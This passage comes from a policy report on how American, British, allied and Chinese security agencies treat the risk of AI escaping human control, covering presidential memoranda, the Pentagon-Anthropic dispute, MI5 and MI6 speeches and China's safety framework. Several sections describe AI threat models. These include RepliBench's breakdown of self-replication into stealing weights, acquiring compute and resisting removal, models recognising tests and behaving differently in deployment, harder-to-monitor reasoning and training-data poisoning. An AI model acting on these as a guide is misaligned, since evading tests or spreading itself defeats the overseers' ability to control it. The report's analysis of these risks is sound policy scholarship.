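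Outside observers disagreed about the memorandum's direction. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) grouped it with Trump's 2 June executive order on AI security and saw in the two "a more cautious, custodial stance" after a period in which developers had a relatively free hand. The privacy group EPIC had already expressed the opposite view in the title of its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) emphasised two aims, faster adoption and protection from foreign theft and manipulation. That description fits the text best, and it also fits Klare's word "custodial", because the administration had become more careful with AI as a valuable possession.

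### The memorandum Trump replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Joe Biden issued on 24 October 2024. Biden had promised such a document in an earlier executive order on AI (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024, *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development*). He also wanted agencies to use more AI. NSM-25's full title includes the phrase "Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Fulfill National Security Objectives", but it ends with the "Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness" of the technology (AGORA, *National Security Memorandum on AI*).

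In NSM-25, Biden defined "AI safety" to include harm from accidents and the unintended behaviour of models. In NSPM-11, Trump defined AI security but not AI safety. Biden also asked a civilian body, the AI Safety Institute, to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. The testers were to check whether a model could help people with hacking or biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development of other models with such abilities. The checks for autonomous behaviour are closer to addressing loss of control than anything in NSPM-11, because the testers were to treat the model itself as a possible source of harm.

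NSM-25 still did not set a policy on superintelligence. The tests were voluntary, and autonomous behaviour was one item on a list that began with hacking. A companion framework did set one firm limit, that agencies must not remove the human from actions critical to a president's decision on using nuclear weapons. Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance", which would include that framework.

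### Directive 3000.09 and the missing update

The Pentagon's main rules on autonomous weapons are older than either memorandum. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, approved the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, to replace the 2012 version. The new directive's stated aims include reducing the probability and consequences of failures in these weapons.

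The best-known rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explain that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. They add that the rule does not require a human in the loop. American policy also does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

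A defence official gave a different account in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, and claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The official said that responsibility for the lawful use of "any AI tool" lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is a sensible way to assign legal blame, but it does not help an operator whose software has stopped responding to commands.

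The directive's rules are meant to prevent a tool from failing. In a letter to Hegseth in June, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, summarised its procedures as ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographical area and allow for termination. The 2012 version mentioned "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which describes an enemy or a thief taking control. Both versions exempt cyberspace systems, so the directive would not cover a software agent that copied itself from one computer to another, as an escaping AI does in most accounts.

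In NSPM-11, Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that, partly to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". Gallego worried that haste might reduce testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he asked how the Pentagon would prevent unintended harm to Americans and allies.

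Others hoped for better definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July while the update was pending, complains that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should count the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

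The deadline passed on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign of a new directive. The classified annex to NSPM-11 was due the same day. There is no public record of that either, although the White House could have issued it without an announcement.

### Who may switch off Claude?

A dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested the government's idea of control. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

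On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Congress wrote the supply-chain laws mainly to stop adversaries from using products the government buys to sabotage or spy on its systems.

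The government argued that a company able to influence its models after selling them could interfere with military operations. On this view, elected leaders and commanders should decide how to use a lawful weapon, and a supplier's conditions take away part of that decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans was incompatible with democratic values. The company also went to court, with mixed results.

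In August, a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another designation, made under a different law, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's influence over its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November. Relations had not broken down completely, since four days after the appeals ruling Amodei signed Trump's order renaming AI.

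The government had good reason to worry about the developer's influence. A military unit has in practice lost control of its AI model if the developer's policy stops the model working, and an enemy might steal or imitate the developer's access. But the government treated this influence only as a danger. Officials who expected to face an uncontrollable model would probably want its developer to keep some means of stopping it, under rules agreed beforehand.

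The dispute was over which humans should control the model, and Anthropic did not base its case on superintelligence either. It objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability, which is a concern about a tool failing, and to surveillance because of what a government might do with a tool that worked.

### Reasons for the tool view

Hegseth and Trump gave rivalry as a reason more openly than any other. Neither named China in his directive, but Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race", and the threat assessments leave little doubt that China was the main rival. In a race, officials can see the harm from delay in a competitor's progress, while the harm from a misaligned system remains hypothetical until something goes wrong. Trump complained that competitors used AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight" and concluded that the United States should move faster, but responsibly.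 He might also have concluded that a careless competitor was the most likely to lose control of its AI, which would be a reason to watch for accidents there.

Armed forces also define their work by their opponents. The Pentagon's rules require testers to check that an autonomous weapon works against "adaptive adversaries", so they look for jamming, deception and hacking. They assume that the weapon itself will not act against them. This assumption has worked well for missiles and radars, which do not adapt to the people testing them.

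The Pentagon's dependence on suppliers has a similar effect. The department buys its frontier models from a few companies rather than training them, so its officials approach problems as customers. They can demand a guarantee, insist on a second supplier or cancel the contract, and Trump told agencies to do all of these things in some form. He directed them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, and allowed exceptions of up to a year. These remedies are much less useful if the whole class of product is dangerous. Officials who concluded that it was would also be casting doubt on systems they had just ordered three million military and civilian staff to try.

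Doubt that superintelligence will ever be built is probably another reason, though it is harder to document. Neither directive mentions superintelligence or AGI, and Congress had to pass a law to make the Pentagon set up a committee on the subject, the AI Futures Steering Committee. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had proved wrong. Models have advanced a great deal since then, which weakens his argument, but an official who still accepts it has no reason to write rules for superintelligence.

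Rivalry is the best supported of these explanations, because both men relied on it in writing. The fact that neither mentions superintelligence is weaker evidence, as such an omission would be in any strategy.

### Do the existing rules already cover the danger?

Defenders of the tool view can reply that an agency doesn't have to believe in superintelligence to protect itself against it. The assurance pillar applies to every AI system an agency adopts. If operators cannot monitor and correct a system, the agency should reject it, whether the cause is a software bug or a system pursuing its own goals. NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to produce a joint strategy on AI risk and standard testing methods. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* predicts that both will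 affect what agencies buy.

Treating AI as a tool works well for most of what the Pentagon buys now. A drone that doesn't respond to its recall signal poses the same problem for its crew whatever the cause, and a tester can reject it without a theory of machine intentions. Research that makes such a drone easier to correct might also help with later, more capable systems.

But testing gives less assurance as models become more capable. Testers predict how a system will behave in service from how it behaves in trials, but researchers have found that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. A system much more intelligent than its testers could behave well in trials and then badly in use. Trump's wording makes this harder to address. It requires agencies to assure that systems are "designed to be" controllable, so a supplier could argue that a sound design is enough.

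The rules also apply too late. They take effect when an agency adopts a system, but a superintelligence might escape from a company that is still training it. Neither NSPM-11 nor Directive 3000.09 would give military testers authority over that company.

Hegseth's January instructions also work against the rules. Officials must deploy a new model within 30 days, which leaves little time to study it, and his Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that Congress has not put into law. Trump's memorandum outranks Hegseth's strategy, but programme managers must report their speed every month, and neither document requires them to raise doubts as often.

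People can also lose control of decisions while every system passes its tests. An officer with a few seconds to approve each of a hundred targets still approves each one, but is hardly exercising judgement. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, because AI shortens the time in which anyone can intervene. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, written for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano regard the rapid spread of AI through the Pentagon as "a reconfiguration of decision-making authority".

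The present rules help guard against failures in AI tools and give some protection against the early stages of loss of control. They do not address a system that can mislead its testers or escape before the government buys it, abilities that would distinguish a superintelligence from other equipment.

### The Senate and nuclear launch

Congress could put some of these rules into law so that the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year. Much of the text on AI came from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it. The committee encouraged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous systems and largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons.

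The draft would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene, shut it down and take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, near misses and "unintended behavior", a kind of count that Hegseth left out in January. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee made the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking the weapons, and that the department had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

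The committee's firmest limit would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties, including Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu and Ken Buck, had sought such a ban in 2023. If the committee's ban became law, it would restore, in a stronger form, some of the protection lost with NSM-25's framework. Its passage was uncertain in the summer, when the House had a more limited version of the bill and the two chambers still had to agree.

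The ban would be a real limit on the state's own AI, and of the six signs, that is the one that requires a state to give up the most. But it is weak evidence that senators fear superintelligence. A mistaken launch would be a catastrophic failure of a tool, and a senator could vote to prevent one without having any opinion about machines beyond human control. The armed forces would also give up little, because American commanders already say they want a human to make the launch decision.

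The committee did not adopt a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from nuclear targeting. An AI system could therefore interpret the warning of an attack, select the targets and draft the president's options, as long as a person made the final choice.

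## What have British and allied intelligence services said about losing control of AI?

The heads of Britain's two best-known intelligence services have both warned in public that AI might escape human control. Ken McCallum, who runs MI5, the domestic security service, gave his warning in October 2025, five months before the US agencies published their sentence about humans keeping control. Blaise Metreweli, who runs MI6, the foreign intelligence service, gave hers in December 2026 and proposed crisis hotlines with China. Both explained more of what might go wrong than the American assessment did, but people would still cause most of the dangers they listed.

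### McCallum's "next frontier"

McCallum gives a public threat update every autumn. It is the nearest British equivalent to the US Annual Threat Assessment, although it is one agency head's speech rather than a text negotiated by several agencies. His *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025*, delivered on 16 October, was mostly about terrorists, Russia, Iran and China, and he gave figures for these threats. For example, MI5 and the police had disrupted 19 late-stage attack plots since the start of 2020, and MI5 was investigating 35% more people for involvement in state threats than a year earlier. He raised AI near the end, calling it "one last risk I can't ignore".

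MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, first described how adversaries were using AI. Would-be terrorists were trying to use it for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyberattacks. He then praised AI as a tool for his own teams, who used it to find the one picture among many that showed a gun, or a phrase in suspects' messages that revealed an assassination plot. He raised loss of control only after this, saying that MI5 also had to "scope out the next frontier", meaning possible risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control".

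McCallum's wording describes loss of control much more clearly than anything in the American documents. When Tulsi Gabbard told Congress about machines that might violate American interests, she could have meant enemy drones. McCallum had already discussed people who misuse AI, so a system that evades oversight is a separate problem, in which the overseers lose control of their own AI. He also set aside the usual test of hostile intent, saying that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

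British law may make it easier for MI5 to justify an interest in a domestic AI laboratory than it is for American agencies whose remit is mainly foreign. The Security Service Act of 1989 gives MI5 the job of protecting national security in general, and mentions espionage, terrorism and sabotage only as particular cases.

McCallum hedged heavily. He spoke of "potential future risks", called himself a tech optimist on the whole and said he was not forecasting Hollywood film scenarios. His passage on uncontrolled AI contained no cases or numbers, unlike his passages on Iran and Russia. The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had "begun work on tackling" rogue AI, which is a little stronger than his claim that the public would expect MI5, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the government's AI Security Institute to be thinking deeply about the problem. He added, "We're on the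 case", but did not say how many people were working on it.

### A centre for assessing AI threats

A year later, in his update of 13 October 2026, McCallum announced the launch of an AI Threat Assessment Centre, according to Khanna's *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). A staffed centre is stronger evidence of concern than a speech, but only if its staff study uncontrolled AI, and the threats that attracted most attention that day were familiar ones.

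Egypt Independent's *UK in 'new era of national security' as AI supercharges rising threats* (2026), a reprint of CNN's report, led with the prospect of AI strengthening states and terrorists. In the opinion piece *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, Adler (2026) quoted McCallum on terrorists who wanted AI to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, "with AI-enabled drones adding a new twist", and noted a warning about biological weapons. These are all concerns about adversaries using AI. A Reuters summary, published by Al-Monitor as *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026), did name "the development of artificial intelligence" itself as a threat, next to Iran and Russia. But journalists chose the categories in that list, and MI5 might categorise the threats differently.

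Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, which has worked from MI5's headquarters since 2003, suggests what an AI centre could become. It sets the national terrorism threat level independently of ministers. An AI centre with similar standing could tell the government that a British or American company was losing control of its models, even if ministers would rather not hear it. If its analysts only studied how extremists use chatbots, the AI centre would be a useful extension of MI5's existing work.

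### MI6 in 2025 and 2026

Metreweli gave her first public speech as chief of MI6 at the agency's London headquarters on 15 December 2025, two months after McCallum's warning. She treated AI mainly as something her officers had to get better at. Harding (2025), in *Britain's new spy chief Blaise Metreweli*, reported that she wanted them to "master technology" and the power of AI to combat the threats facing Britain. Her concern about control, in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025*, was which people had it. She said that control of new technologies was passing from states to companies, and sometimes to individuals.

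In her second speech, at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026, Metreweli also questioned whether people would have control of AI at all. Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?* quotes her as saying that MI6 was especially concerned about "unprecedented leaps" in what AI could do. Because recursive self-improvement was "imminent", she said, the world needed mechanisms to "ensure AI capabilities don't surge beyond our ability to oversee or control them".

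Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then helps to build one more capable still. Developers could in principle keep control by directing and checking every round, but the rounds might become too quick for anyone to check. Metreweli therefore gave an account of how people might lose control, which the US agencies had left out, and "imminent" is a much bolder word than McCallum's "future". Her forecast was still general, and she gave no date by which it could be proved wrong.

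Metreweli's most quoted phrase was "potentially catastrophic risks". According to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026), she used it for risks that MI6 and its partners are tracking, in which AI might help people obtain or develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons, or attack critical national infrastructure and the cryptography that protects data. These risks all involve people using AI to do damage, rather than AI escaping human control. Gulf News put both in one headline, but Metreweli treated them as separate concerns in the speech and used the word "tracking" for the catastrophic risks.

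In the official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli also warned of "unprecedented danger" as autonomous tools become easier to obtain at a time of international tension. This line is ambiguous, but it follows a passage on sabotage and other hostile acts short of war, in which she warned of misunderstanding, miscalculation and escalation. She was probably thinking of autonomous systems that make a crisis between states worse, because a government misuses them or because they fail. Her remark about self-improvement is better evidence that she fears loss of control.

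MI6 may already be gathering intelligence on the risk of losing control of AI. Metreweli said that the agency was tracking leaps in capability and was "with the labs", which suggests some access to developers. The Intelligence Services Act 1994 directs MI6 to collect information on the "actions or intentions of persons" abroad. That wording is an awkward fit for an AI model, which is not a person, but an MI6 officer could lawfully try to learn whether the engineers at a foreign laboratory were struggling to control one. Metreweli did not say publicly that anyone had been ordered to do so.

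Much else stayed the same between the two speeches. In Doha she repeated that conflict was not inevitable, again made human agency her theme, and gave a long account of Russia's war in Ukraine. She still wanted MI6 to use AI and described the agency as an early adopter. Her practical advice was about the most immediate danger. According to Al-Monitor's *UK spy chief urges collective action over AI 'peril'* (2026), she predicted "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption" and told states, businesses and individuals to follow their national cybersecurity guidance.

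### Hotlines and a "one-way door"

Metreweli asked AI developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators test the most advanced models before release, give defenders priority when a model has serious offensive abilities, and keep a human at the point of decision as systems become more autonomous (Lin, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*, 2026). She expected regulation to lag behind the technology, so she wanted companies to act before the law required it.

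Models have to be tested before release because some releases are irreversible. "Released models cannot be recalled," Metreweli said. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If researchers later find a dangerous ability in one, the developer can publish a corrected version, but people who have the old one can keep it.

Metreweli acknowledged that China was a challenge to British security, but argued that the two governments could still agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and the principle that "humans, not algorithms, must remain in control". This was the most unusual part of the speech, because intelligence chiefs usually discuss China as the source of a threat, and she was describing a danger that Britain and China might share.

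A hotline would be most useful for telling an accident from an attack. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and began breaking into British computers to find more processing power. It would look like a Chinese operation to British analysts, who might recommend retaliation. A prompt call from Beijing, with technical details that helped engineers recognise the agent, could prevent that and speed up the search for copies. The call would work only if Beijing were willing to admit the accident and London were willing to believe it. Both governments would also need officials with the authority to make companies disconnect servers, or they could do little more than share information.

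None of this exists yet. According to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6's chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026), Metreweli announced no agreement or timetable, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which Britain and China both backed in 2023, did not create a hotline either. MI6 may have done some of the groundwork, since Metreweli spoke of "quiet channels" to adversaries who are "often just as concerned by the extraordinary changes in our world". She did not name the adversaries, and the changes she meant included war as well as AI.

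### Burnham's compact

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had raised the same subject five days before the Doha speech. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon reach a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction. He plans to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. He will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

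The resemblance between the two speeches is probably not a coincidence. The head of MI6 answers to the foreign secretary, and Metreweli presented her proposals as part of Britain's plans for the G20. Her warning is therefore good evidence of British policy, but weaker evidence that MI6 reached its own conclusion about self-improving AI. McCallum's warning is stronger evidence of an intelligence service's independent view, because he gave it more than a year before Burnham's announcement, under a different prime minister.

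Incident disclosure would be the compact's most valuable provision for loss of control, because a country that had an early failure could warn the others. But the G20 works by consensus, and its members include the United States, China and Russia, so the final wording may be weak. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. British law does not currently impose on companies the commitments he is seeking from other governments.

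### The institute that studies the problem

The British government does most of its technical work on uncontrolled AI outside the intelligence services. Rishi Sunak's government founded the AI Safety Institute within the science ministry in November 2023, at the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025 Keir Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a greater focus on crime and national security, including work with the defence ministry's laboratory.

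After the name change, the institute's staff continued to study loss of control as well as adversary use. In *RepliBench* (2025), for example, Black and colleagues divided an AI system's escape into abilities that they could test separately. To spread by itself, a model would have to obtain a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), get money and computing power, install itself on new machines and survive attempts to remove it. The researchers gave models tasks for each ability and found that the best models of the time could do many of them, such as renting servers from a cloud provider, but struggled with others, such as passing strict identity checks. The institute also launched a research fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with an initial £15 million.

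Britain has public staff and funding for studying loss of control under that name. Neither the threat assessment nor the defence directives show the same in the United States. The institute also publishes uncomfortable findings. For example, it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. Its main weakness is a lack of legal power. It needs companies' permission to test their models, and it cannot stop a release.

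Britain's science officials were also concerned about control before its intelligence services talked about it. In its 2021 National AI Strategy, the government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Two years later, in *Future Risks of Frontier AI*, the Government Office for Science wrote that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable systems that people had failed to control. When McCallum mentioned the institute alongside MI5 and GCHQ, he brought the security services into a discussion that civilians had begun.

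### AI on the risk register

Civil-emergency planners have also listed AI, but in a category that requires little preparation. In the 2023 National Risk Register, the Cabinet Office separated acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks, from chronic risks, which weaken a country over time. It listed AI as a chronic risk, with harms such as disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness. In July 2025 it moved the chronic risks into a separate Chronic Risks Analysis, which also covers problems such as antimicrobial resistance.

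For an acute risk, planners score a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and make a department responsible for it. Local emergency services can then work out how many pumps or hospital beds they would need. Chronic risks have no such scenario. This approach suits slow changes, such as the spread of disinformation or a gradual handover of decisions to machines, but is much less suited to an AI agent that copies itself across several countries in a weekend.

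Planners would find it hard to write a scenario for an escaped superintelligence, because they usually estimate likelihood from past events or from intelligence about an enemy's plans, and nobody has either in this case. But they have worked with thin evidence before, since the register includes severe space weather, for which the standard example is a solar storm in 1859. The public register is a shortened version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which may cover AI more fully.

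### The armed forces want more of it

Britain's armed forces are trying to adopt AI faster. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web", due in 2027, that will use AI to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The review called for AI and autonomous systems throughout the forces, and its main concern was that Britain was adopting them too slowly. The Ministry of Defence had set one firm limit in its 2022 Defence AI Strategy, promising to keep nuclear weapons under human political control however it used AI. Like the American proposals on nuclear launch, this limit rules out almost nothing that the forces want.

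Military intelligence officers are also organised around enemies. Lieutenant General Matthew Jones, who leads the nearly 4,000 people of Defence Intelligence, listed threats to Britain on 20 November 2026 in his *Chief of Defence Intelligence speech at Cambridge Intelligence Seminar*. AI appeared in the list as an "exponential rise in AI driven offensive cyber-attacks", alongside East Asia's military build-up and hostile operations against Britain and its allies. He said his staff provide insight into "adversary capabilities and developments, and their intent to use those against us". This is almost exactly the old formula of capability and intent, and an AI system without a hostile government behind it does not obviously fit that description of their work.

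Jones also told a story that shows how hard it is to choose warning signs, even against a known enemy. In the early 1980s, KGB officers in London had to count the lights left on late at night in the Ministry of Defence, because Moscow thought busy offices might mean a coming attack. Jones doubted this was ever a good indicator. Analysts watching for an AI system slipping out of control would have even less experience to help them choose warning signs.

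### Allied services and NATO

The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, responded to Metreweli within hours at a defence conference in California. He praised AI's potential for research into disease and for food and water security. In comments reported by Gulf News, he said AI was "like any technology" and people just had to make sure that it was "properly directed for the right things". Metreweli had warned that people might become unable to direct AI, whereas Ratcliffe assumed they could and was concerned with the purpose.

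The governments of other close allies have acknowledged that AI could be hard to control, while their intelligence services have written mostly about enemies' use of AI. Australia, Canada and the Netherlands backed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as well as deliberate misuse. A year later the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of Canada's signals intelligence agency, published its *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025–2026*, which featured AI prominently as a technology that was amplifying threats from criminals and hostile states.

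In his Annual Threat Assessment of February 2025, Mike Burgess, the head of Australia's domestic security service, took the unusual step of declassifying part of an outlook to 2030. He expected AI to help foreign spies exploit personal data and to make disinformation and deepfakes more effective. The outlook covered five years, so he could not have left out uncontrolled AI merely because it was more than a year away, as American analysts might have. Both documents predate the incidents of 2026, so they are weak evidence of what the two services believe now.

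NATO comes closer to the subject in its rules for members' own systems. In the AI strategy they adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, the allies committed to "governability", which means that operators must be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The allies thus acknowledged that their own AI could be dangerous even with no enemy involved. But they treated the danger as a tool failure that operators could fix by switching the system off, and did not provide for a system that prevents its operators from doing so.

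## How do the Chinese and Russian security establishments class the risk?

Chinese regulators described the risk of AI escaping human control earlier and in more detail than US intelligence agencies did. But those regulators are civilians, and China's army and main intelligence service write mostly about enemies using AI and about AI tools failing. Russian strategy documents describe AI as something Russia must master.

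### The regulators' framework

The main Chinese text began as *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), from TC260, the committee that writes China's technical cybersecurity standards. Among many more ordinary risks, it lists the possibility of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and trying to take control from people. The drafters described no enemy behind this, so they meant loss of control rather than use by an adversary. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* places this risk among the "extreme scenarios" and compares the first version to a declaration of goals and principles.

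Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Geopolitechs explains that, in the intervening year, large models had developed into agents and small open-source models had made the technology easier to obtain. The drafters added a principle of preventing loss of control. They also wanted people to make the final decision at critical stages and to be able to cut a system off in an extreme case. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern about two dangers, the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The first is mainly a danger of adversary use, because it depends on someone misusing the models.

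In a commentary reported by China Daily (2025), the researcher Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory went further, calling the new emphasis on human control a "major leap". Wang wrote that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, published the commentary on its website, so it evidently found talk of human survival acceptable, though publication does not make Wang's view official policy.

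The framework is guidance that companies can legally ignore. In practice, it matters mainly as a plan for later standards, which regulators can make compulsory. It is also better evidence of engineers' views than of generals' views. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reports that the government drafted version 2.0 with research organisations and leading companies, and Sheehan and Singer read it as a guide to the views of technical experts and policy advisers.

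### A broad idea of national security

China's national security white paper of May 2025 comes from closer to the top of the state. It follows Xi Jinping's "holistic" approach, which The Diplomat (2025) describes as extending national security to areas such as cyberspace, AI, biosecurity and public health. The list is so broad that AI's inclusion is weak evidence of alarm. In the same paper, the Chinese government (2025) nevertheless opposes "overstretching" the concept of national security, probably with American export controls in mind.

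The white paper makes political security, meaning the Communist Party's continued leadership, the "fundamental task", and this affects what Chinese officials mean by control. Since 2023, China has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a chatbot that criticises the Party is out of control in one official sense, even if an engineer could easily correct it. Officials also use "controllable" for technology that does not depend on foreign suppliers, a concern similar to Trump's in NSPM-11. A Chinese call for controllable AI may therefore refer to censorship, supply chains or an AI system that nobody can stop.

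Xi was somewhat more specific in April 2025, when he told a Politburo study session that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for systems to monitor the technology, give early warning and respond to emergencies. Two months earlier, the Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued a revised national emergency plan that covered AI security. In 2024 the Party's Central Committee had listed AI oversight near biosecurity in its public-safety reforms. Chinese leaders have begun to handle AI through the offices that deal with hazards.

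A general plan of this kind is a modest commitment, because ministries and provinces write the detailed plans under it. But the Party needs less preparation than a Western government to stop a company. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, regulators ordered app stores to remove its app. Officials could presumably order a data centre offline in the same way, but this would work only if they knew which one and acted before the system had spread.

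### The Ministry of State Security

China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) does work that Britain divides between MI5 and MI6. It warns the public about spies through an account on the social network WeChat, and its posts on AI have dealt with foreign intelligence services, leaked secrets and corrupted data. In August 2025, for example, it warned about "data poisoning", in which someone plants false material in the text used to train a model. It cited research in which harmful output rose by 11.2% when 0.01% of the training text was false.

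This would be adversary use if a foreign intelligence service planted the bad data, and a tool failure if careless engineers let it in. Engineers could retrain the model in either case. The ministry writes these posts to make citizens more careful, so they are weak evidence of what it tells Party leaders about loss of control.

### The army between the Party and the machine

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI for much the same reasons as the Pentagon does. China's 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as approaching, and in 2022 Xi told the Party congress that the military should develop unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities faster. PLA theorists expect victory to go to the side that is first to understand the battlefield and make decisions.

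In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed articles by Chinese defence experts and found doubts that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat and fears that they could escalate a crisis. Writers in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued in 2025 that AI should assist commanders but not replace them, and that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately. PLA Daily articles have to be politically acceptable, but they are not doctrine or orders. All these concerns are about AI failing as a tool.

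Chinese diplomats came closer to addressing loss of control in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In 2018 they proposed a ban on weapons that are lethal, work without human intervention, cannot be terminated, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon that could not be terminated and learned in this way would be beyond its makers' control. However, the ban would have covered only weapons with all five features, and no army is likely to order one that it cannot switch off, so the PLA would have been free to build almost any autonomous weapon it wanted.

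The Chinese Communist Party's principles make it harder for the army to delegate decisions to AI. "The Party commands the gun" has been a rule since Mao, and political officers share authority with commanders to enforce it. They can watch a colonel, promote him or have him arrested, but they can't control software in these ways. An AI system that made its own decisions about force would weaken the Party's control over the army even if it performed perfectly.

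The same principle could also favour automation. Xi has removed many senior officers, and in October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, one of the two vice-chairmen of the commission that runs the armed forces. A leader who distrusts his generals might prefer a machine that belongs to no faction and cannot be bribed, as long as he believes it will obey. PLA writers usually resolve the tension by leaving the decision to the commander and automating the work that supports it. American officers say much the same, and in both militaries human approval could become a formality.

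*From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of NSPM-11 by a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, also describes the military danger in terms of trust and speed. It suggests that officers who rely too much on AI could more quickly mistake a local clash for a strategic signal. It finds that military AI lacks the mature crisis communications that exist for nuclear weapons.

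### Are the warnings sincere?

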